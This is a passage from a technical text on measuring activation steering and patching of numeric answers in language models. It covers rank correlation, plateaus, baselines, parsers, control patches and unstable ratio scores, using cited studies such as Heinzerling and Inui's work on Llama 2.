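A single patch produces one new answer. If it moves a birth year from 1902 to 1957, the result doesn't show whether half as large a change to the activation would have moved the year half as far, or whether the opposite change would have moved it back. Researchers test this by editing the activation in steps. They choose a direction in the model's activation space, written as a vector d, and add different amounts of it to the activation h:

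$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

The number α is the strength of the edit, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. This design, often called activation steering, has no source run, so we can't divide by the source run's shift as we do in the value shift ratio. The score instead measures whether the number the model writes rises and falls with α.

### Finding a direction for a number

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for such directions in four open models, including Llama 2 7B and 13B, in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. For each property, such as birth year or population, they asked about 1,000 well-known people or places, using questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They read the number from the generated text and saved the model's state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

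They then used partial least squares regression (PLS), which finds the directions in the saved states that vary most closely with the numbers. Let each row of X be one entity's state and let y contain the model's answers, both with their averages subtracted. The first direction is

$$w = \frac{X^\top y}{\|X^\top y\|}$$

Partial least squares (PLS) finds a direction by weighting each dimension of the state according to how strongly that dimension varies with the answer. It then removes what this direction explains and repeats the calculation to find the next one. Principal component analysis, a more common method, finds the directions in which the states vary most, whether or not they relate to the answer.

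The regression predicts the number the model gives, even if that number is wrong. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions out of a possible 5,120 predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

### Rank correlation

A direction can predict the answer without influencing it, so Heinzerling and Inui edited the states of 100 entities that they hadn't used in the regression. They tried 80 strengths along each direction, covering the range of values for the original 1,000 entities. Each edit covered five layers and up to four tokens around the name.

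Their score is the Spearman rank correlation between strength and answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, which replaces every value with its rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(\text{rank}(\alpha),\, \text{rank}(y))}{\sigma_{\text{rank}(\alpha)}\; \sigma_{\text{rank}(y)}}$$

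Equal answers each get the average of their ranks. If five increasing strengths produce 1880, 1890, 1902, 1950 and 2012, the rank correlation between strength and answer is 1. If the last two answers are swapped, it is 0.9. Steering in the wrong direction gives a negative correlation.

Ranks make results comparable even though strength has no natural unit and years and populations have very different scales. They also prevent one absurdly large answer from dominating the score, because it can only take the highest rank.

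These are the results for four properties in Llama 2 13B:

| Property | R² of the regression | Rank correlation after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation is the hardest of the four to predict from the model's states, but it responds most consistently to editing. How well a number can be predicted is therefore a poor guide to how well it can be controlled. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, though, because the regression combines several directions and each edit uses only one. Longitude is also at a disadvantage because it is circular, so an edit that pushes the answer east past 180° moves it from the highest rank to the lowest.

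### Jumps and plateaus

Llama 2 13B gives the population of Zittau, a small German town, as 40,000 without any edit. Here are some of its answers after edits along the main population direction, with edit strengths rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The last row is an invented model for comparison.

| Strength | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zittau | 12,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 10 million | 1.3 billion | 7.5 billion |
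| Invented | 38,000 | 39,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 | 42,000 | 43,000 |

Both rows have a rank correlation of 1, because the answers are in the same order. Heinzerling and Inui report a correlation of 0.98 for Zittau over all strengths, even though the smallest upward push multiplies the population by 250 and every strength from 0.5 upwards gives 7.5 billion. They suggest that the model tends to give numbers that are common in its training text, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the world. They conclude that the response is monotonic but not linear.

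Rank correlation penalises plateaus only mildly. Suppose the answer never moves the wrong way, and the n strengths divide into plateaus of lengths t₁, t₂ and so on, each with a single answer. The formula for ρ then reduces to

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i^3 - t_i)}{n^3 - n}}$$

With 80 strengths, a model that writes only two different numbers and switches between them halfway gets a correlation of 0.87. That is higher than the average of 0.84 for birth years, which Heinzerling and Inui describe as highly monotonic. A response with three equally long plateaus gets 0.94, and one with ten gets 0.995. A correlation around 0.85 can therefore come from a gradual but slightly irregular response or from one abrupt switch.

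The model's answers about Karl Popper's birth year show both kinds of response. Without any edit, the model correctly answers 1902. The table gives its answers at the two ends of the range for four of the birth-year directions.

| Direction | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1815 | 1902 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| Second | 1902 | 1902 | 1955 | 0.87 |
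| Fifth | 1880 | 1902 | 2012 | 0.98 |
| Sixth | 1906 | 1902 | 1929 | 0.39 |

The correlation along the second direction is 0.87, even though no negative strength changes the answer. It is higher along the first, at 0.91, although the answer drops to 1619 at a strength of −0.4 and jumps back to 1888 at −0.8.

Averaging over entities can also hide jumps. If the model's answers for 100 people's birth years each jump once, but at different intervention strengths, the average year rises smoothly. Counting the distinct answers for each entity, or reporting the length of the longest plateau, would reveal the jumps.

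### Slopes and calibration curves

A slope measures how much the answer changes per unit of strength. Along the fifth direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year rises by 110 years between strengths 0 and 1, but falls by only 22 between 0 and −1. One slope for the whole range would hide this difference, so a separate slope for each side is more useful. For populations, a slope on a logarithmic scale is more informative. The answer for Zittau's population rises from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, and the first tenth of the positive range accounts for nearly half of that rise on a logarithmic scale but about 0.1% of it in ordinary units.

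*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) shows the advantage of measuring slopes over counting signs, though its answers aren't numbers. It pushes states along a direction that separates "yes" from "no" and measures the logit difference between "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The difference rises by 2.39 logits per unit of strength when the model answers yes or no, but by only 0.46 when it answers with letters and B means correct. The effect has the right sign in 14 of 14 cases in the first format and 13 of 14 in the second, so counting signs would barely distinguish them.

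Another option is to fit an S-shaped curve and report its midpoint, the strength at which the response is half complete. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) favors this over comparing responses at one strength, because that comparison depends on the strength chosen. For Zittau, the halfway answer on a logarithmic scale is about 17 million, which the model passes between strengths 0.1 and 0.2. If the answer for a second town reached 7.5 billion at a much higher strength, but still by 0.7, the two towns would look identical at 0.7.

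A calibration curve plots the number the model writes against the target number for each intervention. Perfect control gives a straight diagonal line. A parallel line above the diagonal means that the answers are too high by a constant amount, and a flatter line means that large changes fall short. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) made such a plot for release dates in Llama 2 7B. He fitted a curve through the model's states for songs, films and books, then added the point on the curve for each target year from 1950 to 2020. Only the target year was chosen separately for each intervention, and the fitted curve and a fixed multiplier determined the length of the added vector.

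Modell recorded the probability of every year from 1945 to 2025 for 1,400 works. His score is the probability of a year within two years of the target. It peaked when he edited layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's decade, and edits from layer 20 on had no effect. The plot shows diagonal streaks, so the answers followed the target to some extent. But its colour scale stops at a probability of 0.1, so even the darkest points may mark years that the model would write only one time in ten. Even with the two-year window, a model whose answers were always three years late would score zero, although a calibration curve would show it as a line three years above the diagonal.

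### Side effects on other numbers

An edit meant for birth years may change every number the model produces. To check, Heinzerling and Inui applied each direction while asking the model about a different property, and again correlated the strength of the edit with the model's answer. For example, the strength of the birth-year edit had a correlation of 0.68 with the death years that Llama 2 13B gave.

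| Model | Average for the targeted property | Average for other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the 7B model, the side effects are almost as consistent as the intended effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model uses a general representation of small and large for different properties, and turns it into years or metres depending on the question. They think the 13B model also has more specific directions, but say this needs more work to confirm.

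The 13B average of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population. The average covers at most nine properties, and the paper reports it with a spread of ±0.07. If that spread is a standard deviation, 0.55 is more than four standard deviations below the mean, but in a set of nine or fewer values, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. Either the figures come from different calculations or the spread measures something else, and the paper doesn't explain which. The gap between the two models is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

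Rank correlation also does not measure the size of a side effect. If the birth-year direction steadily raised the model's answer for a town's elevation from 360 to 365 metres, the correlation would be as high as if it had steadily raised the answer to 3,000. Dividing each property's slope by that property's standard deviation across entities would allow a fair comparison of effect sizes between properties.

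Some side effects are also reasonable. A person born 50 years later should normally die later too, and Heinzerling and Inui point out that latitude and population are correlated in the real world. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) tests for such consequences by using PLS to shift numbers such as birth years, death years and latitudes inside the model and checking whether the answers to comparison questions change accordingly. If a person's birth year inside the model is shifted from 1985 to 2020, the model should no longer say that they are older than someone born in 2000.

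### Counting answers that become larger

Zhu and colleagues used a simpler score in their study of addition in Mistral 7B. They counted an intervention as successful if the new answer was larger than the original. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from its state at the last token of the prompt, and used the probe's weights as the direction of larger answers. They then added this direction with a strength of 2 at several consecutive layers, at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated.

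Editing layers 14 to 19 gave the highest success rate, 0.73 over 1,000 problems. With that many problems, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points. The success rate varied across layers in a similar way when the edits pushed in the opposite direction to get smaller answers.

For 2936 + 3519, the intervention at layers 14 to 19 changed the answer from 6455 to 12515. An answer of 6456 would also have counted as a success. The size of the change matters because the probe predicts the logarithm of the answer. If the model used this logarithmic value directly, the same intervention should multiply every answer by roughly the same factor, here about 1.9. Comparing the factors across problems would test this, but the success rate does not.

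Zhu and colleagues also tried to set the answer to a chosen value. They calculated how far to shift the model's state so that the probe would output the new number, but the model kept giving the original answer. So a direction that usually makes answers larger may not give precise control over them.

### Measuring the chance level

An intervention can raise the answer, lower it or leave it the same. Because no change counts as a failure, the chance level for the success rate can be below 0.5. If a random vector changes the answer in only 20% of problems and is equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance level is 0.1, and a success rate of 0.73 should be compared with that instead of 0.5.

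For a particular problem, it can also be well above 0.5. The sum of two four-digit numbers is between 2000 and 19998. If an edit replaced the answer 6455 with a random number from that range, the answer would increase 75% of the time. Disruption can also favour one direction, for example by making the model write an extra digit.

Zhu and colleagues therefore used two baselines. In the random baseline, they added a random vector of the same length. In the null baseline, they added a rescaled copy of the model's own state, which lengthens the state without changing its direction. They plot the baseline rates but don't give the numbers, and report that the probe direction beats the null baseline by a large margin.

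Rank correlation needs a baseline too. With 80 independent measurements, a correlation of 0.22 would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but these measurements aren't independent, because interventions at neighbouring strengths are nearly the same. A random direction that made the answer jump once, halfway through the range of strengths, would score 0.87 or −0.87. These scores would average about zero over many random directions, but a researcher who tries several directions and keeps the best one will often find a high score by chance. Heinzerling and Inui compared their regressions with versions trained on shuffled labels, but they report no equivalent for the edits, so the side effects are the closest thing to a baseline.

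### Opposite pushes and random directions in newer models

Pushing in both directions can expose an effect that has nothing to do with the direction's meaning. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked Gemma 3 4B to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs after a gain or loss. They pushed its state along a direction that separates settled gains and losses from ones that are still open, which is known to affect how people gamble. These are the average changes from the unsteered wager:

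| Strength | −50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wager (francs) | 11.80 | 7.24 | 8.21 | 15.24 | 12.80 |

The wager also rises at −50, and the median change is zero at every strength, although the positive strengths alone could look like a weak effect. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction doesn't reliably control the wager. If we include the unsteered run as a change of 0, the rank correlation between strength and average change is 0.6, close to the 0.65 that Heinzerling and Inui report for population. With only six points, this correlation could easily arise by chance.

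In a stricter test, Martorell and Bianchi (2026, *Don't Ask*) had eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, and pushed the models' states along a direction for the property being rated. They used the expected value over the ten digits as the score. The rating moved significantly in the intended direction in 25 of 32 cases. Ratings under the positive and negative pushes differed by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the property.

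In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi repeated the test with 20 random directions of the same length. Only four of the eight effects were larger than all 20 random ones. A random direction would beat 20 others one time in 21, so four out of eight is far more than chance would produce. But in the other four, at least one random direction changed the rating as much as the intended one did. The other six models had no random baseline, so the 25 successes may include more such cases.

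Matched controls can also turn an apparent effect into a null result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* pushed the model's state along a direction from which a probe could read a carry. This did not make the answer with the changed carry any more likely than pushing along three random perpendicular directions did. The push changed only one token at one layer, so the carry might still influence the answer through other positions.

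*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies how Qwen3 4B picks a number from 1 to 30. The researchers edited one of two internal units at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of 17 over 23. They fixed the strength of each edit and predicted the direction of its effect in advance. They then classified each effect as matching the prediction, opposite to it, or unresolved. Changes of up to 0.05 nats were unresolved, so negligible changes did not count as successes.

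The result was as predicted in 70 of 72 cases and unresolved in the other two. The average changes were between 0.32 and 0.64 nats, compared with at most 0.07 for matched controls. However, the count overstates the independent evidence, because each prompt contributes a positive and a negative push, and if the response is roughly linear, the second result follows from the first. The score also treats 17 and 23 as labels, so it doesn't show whether the edits make the model choose larger numbers in general.

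### Choosing the range of strengths

The range of strengths affects every score in this section. Along the second direction for Popper's birth year, the rank correlation is 0.87 over the full range and 0.94 over strengths from 0 to 1. From −1 to 0 it is undefined, because the answer never changes. Heinzerling and Inui say they used the values found in their data because they had no principled method for choosing the range.

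Making an intervention too strong can reverse its effect. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered a small vision-language model, InternVL2-1B, along a direction for the number of objects in an image. Accuracy improved over a broad range of strengths, but stronger steering made it worse. The paper suggests that the direction is a good approximation only near the original state. Whether a study finds that steering helps or harms accuracy can therefore depend on which strengths it tests.

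*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proposes an upper limit, the strength at which the output starts to degenerate. One sign is that the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Another is that its output stops depending on the prompt, which may explain why the answer for Zittau plateaus at 7.5 billion. Asking about other towns at the same strength would test this. If the model answers 7.5 billion for them too, its answer no longer depends on the town.

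## Telling a changed number from a broken output

A patch can change a numeric score without changing the model's calculation. It may move probability to tokens that aren't numbers, stop the model from writing a number, or change the format of the answer.

### Total probability on number tokens

Logit differences and log-odds stay the same when every number becomes less likely by the same factor. The remedy for years, reporting their total probability as well, works for any set of number tokens:

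$$N = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{numbers}} p(v)$$

If a patch lowers the probability of 66 from 0.60 to 0.06 and that of 73 from 0.20 to 0.02, with the rest on words, then N, the total probability on numbers, falls from 0.80 to 0.08. The patch has mainly made the model less likely to write a number. Zhang and colleagues report probability difference alongside logit difference partly because other tokens can absorb probability. A gap between those two scores is a warning sign, but identifying the cause requires N.

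The researcher has to decide which tokens count as numbers, since a minus sign, a currency symbol or the word "forty" can all begin a numerical answer. When each digit is a separate token, N also covers only the start of the answer, and a model that writes "4" may continue with "th".

### The valid-number rate and the parser

The valid-number rate is the share of patched runs whose written answer can be read as a number of the expected kind, such as a four-digit year. It needs a baseline from the unpatched runs, because an intervention can also repair a broken format. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case with labels instead of numbers. One DeepSeek model's answers to reasoning tasks were almost all unreadable before steering. Steering made the model write a label in the expected format, and its measured accuracy rose by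 100 percentage points. The paper calls this a false impression of recovered reasoning.

Problems that gain a readable expression should be counted separately from problems that lose one. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports the first count minus the second for steering on 256 problems. That difference is 0 if steering changes nothing, but also if 30 problems gain a readable expression and 30 others lose one.

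Reading the answer requires a parser, a program that turns text into a number, and the parser's rules can change the result. Heinzerling and Inui added "One word answer only" to their prompts to keep the format stable, but the model's answer for Zittau's population still went from digits (40,000) to a number with a word in it ("10 million"). A parser that ignores number words would read the three largest answers in the earlier table as 10, 1.3 and 7.5. The rank correlation between strength and answer over the six strengths shown would then drop from 1 to −0.71, even though the model's answers are the same.

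Small differences between parsers can also change which outputs count as correct. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) study how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. To measure ordinary accuracy, they compare the first whole number in the output with the right answer. When they switch off neurons, they instead check whether the output starts with the right answer. If the right answer is 99 and the model writes 990, only the second check marks it correct.

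Researchers should finalize the parser before seeing any patched output. Its rules need to cover commas, number words, scientific notation, answers that contain two numbers, and answers cut off by the length limit. Otherwise, they can easily choose the reading that makes a patch look successful.

### Ten runs with unreadable answers

Suppose a researcher tests three patches on the same ten pairs of prompts. The receiving run's answer is always 42 and the source run's is always 66. These results are invented:

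| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 66 | 6 runs | 3 runs | 3 runs |
| Other answers | 60, 54, 54, 42 | None | 42 in 7 runs |
| Unreadable | None | 7 runs | None |
| Valid-number rate | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Exact matches, unreadable runs dropped | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Exact matches, unreadable runs counted as failures | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Average value shift ratio, unreadable runs dropped | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
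| Average value shift ratio, unreadable runs set to 0 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the researcher drops the unreadable runs, patch B looks perfect, although it makes seven of the ten answers unreadable. The comparison with patch A is also unfair, because B's average covers only the three pairs where its output was readable. If A also produces 66 on those three pairs, the two patches tie on every pair where both can be scored.

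Counting unreadable runs as failures removes this advantage. It works well for exact match, where a failure scores 0. For the value shift ratio, though, 0 means the answer didn't move, so patch B gets the same score as patch C, which leaves seven answers at 42 and makes none unreadable.

Reporting the valid-number rate with both versions of the score distinguishes all three patches. It also shows that B's perfect score comes from only three readable runs. For three successes in three runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is 44% to 100%.

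*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether broken outputs are counted. The study steered models towards different types of aphasia, a language impairment, and asked experts to classify the answers. It reports success rates with and without the answers that the experts called "model scrambles".

| Target | Sandwich, scrambles dropped | Cinderella, scrambles dropped | Sandwich, scrambles included | Cinderella, scrambles included |
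|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia in general | 79% | 45% | 56% | 43% |
| Broca's aphasia | 84% | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 74% | 54% | 66% | 51% |

Including the scrambled answers shrinks the sandwich direction's lead from 30 points to 5 for Broca's aphasia, and from 34 points to 13 for aphasia in general. The lead shrinks for aphasia in general because the sandwich direction scrambled 17 of 45 answers, while the Cinderella direction scrambled only 8 of 46.

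### A minimum probability for the candidate answers

*Test, then Route*, the August 2026 study of conditional rules, uses rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". It counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the patch changes which label is more likely and the two labels still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

Suppose a patch leaves "dog" at 0.01 and "cat" at 0.02. "Cat" is now twice as likely as "dog", but the model will almost certainly write something else, so the rule doesn't count this as a flip. With the rule in place, a random vector produced flips in about 2% of cases, and a state from an unrelated item did so in about 4%. The paper reports that the rule sharply reduces the random vector's apparent flips, but it doesn't give the rate without the rule, so we can't tell how many flips were removed.

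The paper fixed its thresholds before the main experiment, but it doesn't explain why it chose 0.30 or test other values. A patch that leaves "dog" at 0.14 and "cat" at 0.17 passes this cutoff, even if a third word has a probability of 0.60. If a patch instead leaves "cat" at 0.29 and spreads the rest over thousands of tokens, it fails, although "cat" is the most likely answer. Requiring a combined probability above two thirds would guarantee that one of the labels is the model's top choice, because the more likely label would be above one third and every other token would be below it.

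For numbers, the rule's cutoff should apply to N, the total probability on all number tokens, rather than to the probability of the two expected answers alone. In the earlier example where a patch changed the answer from 42 to 43, the probability of 43 was 0.71, while 42 and the source answer, 66, had 0.11 between them. A cutoff on those two answers would reject the patch as broken, although the model had just given a different number. A cutoff on N keeps the patch.

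Answers with several tokens need a further check, the valid-number rate. *Test, then Route* also tests two-token answers and applies its cutoff to their first tokens, which always differ. But numbers such as 203 and 208 may share their first token, and a high probability for "2" doesn't guarantee that the model will complete a number.

The cutoff on N is still arbitrary. If the unpatched model has an N of 0.99, a cutoff of 0.30 allows a patch to remove more than two thirds of the probability on numbers. If the unpatched N is 0.35, the same cutoff allows a patch to remove only about a seventh. Reporting N before and after the patch, and repeating the analysis at several cutoffs, shows whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff.

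### Control patches

Even a readable answer may have changed only because the patch disturbed the model. Control patches measure the effect of this disturbance by making a similar intervention without the information under study.

The simplest control replaces an activation with itself. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* uses this control, which should leave the output unchanged, so any change reveals a mistake in the code. The study also notes that a patch can have no effect for reasons unrelated to the task. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information that earlier layers computed for attention, so later computation uses the states from layer 23 onwards only at the final position. Patching a number in the middle of the prompt at those layers therefore can't change the answer, whatever the state contains.

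When the source and receiving runs use different versions of a model, copying a state across may be disruptive in itself. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* controls for this by also copying the state for the same input between the versions. With m for the log-probability margin between the predicted digit and the original one, its score is

$$\Delta = m(\text{opposite carry}) - m(\text{same input})$$

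Suppose the margin is −5 without a patch, −3 after a patch with the opposite carry, and −3.2 after the same-input patch. The opposite-carry patch raises the margin by 2, but the same-input patch raises it by 1.8, so the carry accounts for only 0.2 of the apparent effect.

Another common control uses a random vector of equal size, which can mean the size of the patch's change or the size of the whole state. Suppose the source and receiving states each have length 100 and differ by a vector of length 10. Adding a random vector of length 10 disturbs the receiving state as much as the real patch does. Replacing the state with a random vector of length 100 moves it by about 141, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The disturbance of length 10 is the better comparison for a real patch, because the larger one may break the output.

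Researchers can also copy a state from an unrelated prompt, which is more natural than a random vector. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) did this 50 times for each model on prompts that override a word's usual meaning. Patches from the matching item restored the answer almost completely or overshot, with normalised effects near or above 1, whereas even the best unrelated patch scored below 0. When answers are numbers, this control can also show that a patch carried a specific number, for example if the unrelated prompt's answer is 88 and the patched model writes 88.

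*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two controls in a study of whether models plan rhymes in advance. Copying in the state for a different rhyme word made Gemma-3-27B use the new rhyme in up to 96% of completions. Replacing the state with zeros or with one from an unrelated prompt almost never produced that rhyme, and the upper end of the 95% interval was at most 17% at every layer. The 96% comes from a single prompt, while the control results pool several, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

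When the target is one specific answer, such as 66, a random disturbance will rarely produce it, so it is easy to find a control that almost never does. That control could still move the answer from 42 to 900. A study that measures distance therefore has to score its controls by distance too, and report how often their outputs are valid numbers.

Patching unrelated positions is another control. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) first patches the positions where two prompts differ and then, separately, all the positions where they match. In models that read from left to right, matching positions before the first difference have identical states in both runs, so patching them is the same as patching a state into itself. Matching positions after the first difference are a more informative control, but deeper layers may have copied the number there, so an effect at one of them isn't necessarily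 an artefact.

### When the two answers nearly agree

The value shift ratio divides by the difference between the source and receiving answers, so it becomes unstable when the two answers are close. In this table, the receiving run's answer is 42, and the patched answer has the same meaning in each row.

| Patched answer | Ratio when the source answer is 43 | Ratio when the source answer is 92 |
|---|---|---|
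| 43 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 52 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 92 | 50 | 1 |

If a patch adds 10 to the answer in both pairs, one ratio is 50 times the other. Token scores have the same weakness, as Stolfo and colleagues' score showed when starting probabilities were tiny. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines this weakness in a score for circuits, which is 0 when the circuit reproduces the full model's change between two prompts. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, the score was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger circuit. Such extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's change was close to zero, and the unnormalised gap between circuit and model tended to be small on those prompts. The paper found the same pattern on the greater-than task.

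Code that only prevents division by zero can still produce very large scores when the denominator is small. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model without attention, replaces a denominator of exactly 0 with 1 but leaves a denominator of 0.01 unchanged, so a change of 2 logits would score 200.

Averaging the ratios lets such prompts influence the conclusion. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies how models compute and check arithmetic, calculates the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers on each prompt, then averages these shares. It adds connections to the circuit until the average is between 99% and 101%. An average of 100% could mean that the circuit recovers everything on every prompt, or that it recovers 90% on 99 prompts and 1,090% on one.

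A more stable score adds up the shifts before dividing. For pair i, let s be 1 if the source answer is larger than the receiving answer and −1 if it is smaller:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,(o^*_i - o_i)}{\sum_i |o'_i - o_i|}$$

Suppose one pair has a gap of 1 and the patch moves its answer by 10, while two other pairs each have a gap of 50 and their answers move by 25. The average ratio is 3.67, but the pooled ratio is 60/101, or 0.59. The drawback of pooling is that pairs with large gaps count for more. The median ratio, 0.5, gives every pair the same weight.

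### Outliers and intervals

One absurd answer can also dominate an average of raw errors. If 99 patched answers miss the expected number by 1 and one misses it by a million, the average error is about 10,000. The median error is 1, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the largest 5% and smallest 5% of errors before averaging.

The median and the trimmed mean can both hide frequent failures. The median would still be 1 if 40 of the 100 answers were off by a million. The 5% trimmed mean would jump to about 55,600 with ten such answers, because trimming would remove only five of them. A researcher who uses either measure should also report how many answers miss by more than a stated amount, and should choose the share to trim in advance.

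When the numbers vary widely in size, the median relative error is a better choice. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses it to test a linear probe that predicts a number's base-2 logarithm from Mistral 7B's internal states. The probe's median relative error is 2.3% on a dataset that mixes ordinary and scientific notation, but 19.06% on numbers from scientific papers.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on the particular prompts. The researcher randomly draws as many prompt pairs as the study has, allowing duplicates, and calculates the score. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. In the example with one error of a million, the interval for the average error runs from 1 to about 30,000, while the interval for the median contains only the value 1.

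Resampling should draw whole pairs, including any unreadable runs. The carry study, for example, resampled its 15 natural pairs instead of the 30 results from patching them in both directions. If the two directions always gave the same result, treating the 30 results as independent would make the interval about 29% too narrow.

### Choosing the gap between paired answers

The gap between the paired answers affects the denominator and also determines which components a patch can reveal. If the answers are 42 and 43, a component that registers only whether a number is between 40 and 50 does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect. If they are 42 and 92, that component behaves differently in the two runs, but a component that registers only the last digit behaves the same.

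The gap between the two answers affects which components a patch detects. In GPT-2 XL, where Zhou and colleagues found waves with short and long periods, a patch between 42 and 92 would miss components that carry only short waves, because the gap of 50 is a multiple of all four short periods (2, 2.5, 5 and 10). A patch between 42 and 43 would make the components that carry long waves look unimportant.

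These two pairs also differ in which digit changes, so if each digit is its own token, a first-token score can detect only the change from 42 to 92. Including the pair 39 and 40, which are one apart but share no digit in the same place, separates the effect of numerical distance from that of shared digits. The pair 42 and 87 adds a case where the numbers are far apart and both digits differ.

Hindupur and colleagues chose pairs with different first digits so that the patch's effect would be visible at the first token. About 90% of all pairs of two-digit numbers meet this condition, but it excludes every pair within the same ten, such as 42 and 43. The patching results therefore give little evidence about how the model compares the closest numbers.

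Researchers can report results separately for small, medium and large gaps between the paired answers, or plot each answer's shift against the gap. If the patch carries the number perfectly, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. If the patch adds 10 regardless of what the source run contains, the points lie on a flat line at 10. The plot involves no division, so small gaps don't distort it. No patching study appears to have varied the gap systematically while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

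### Several scores for the same patch

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends recording results in a table with one row per patching experiment and one column per metric. No study seems to do this for numbers with both token scores and distance scores. The carry study comes close, since it scores the same patches by target digit, complete answer and generated text, but not by distance.

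Hindupur and colleagues sort the answers to 400 patched prompts into categories, including hybrids that combine digits from two numbers, and publish examples. Their patches carry the position of the larger number instead of its value, so a successful patch should make the model choose the smaller number in the receiving prompt. The table below adds the signed value shift ratio to three of their examples.

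| Numbers in source prompt | Numbers in receiving prompt | Expected answer | Patched answer | First token | Whole answer | Signed value shift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 61 | 12, 61 | 12 | 12 | Right | Right | −1.29 |
| 55, 70 | 55, 33 | 33 | 30 | Right | Wrong | −1.67 |
| 71, 89 | 71, 52 | 52 | 59 | Right | Wrong | −0.67 |

In the top row, the patch works exactly as predicted, but the ratio is strongly negative because the answer moves from 61 to 12, away from the source answer of 99. In the other two rows, the researchers replaced the whole state at the last digit of the second number, and the model wrote the first digit of the expected answer followed by the last digit of the source answer. A first-token score counts both hybrids as successes, while an exact match counts both as failures. Only the distance from the expected answer shows that one missed by 3 and the other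 by 7.
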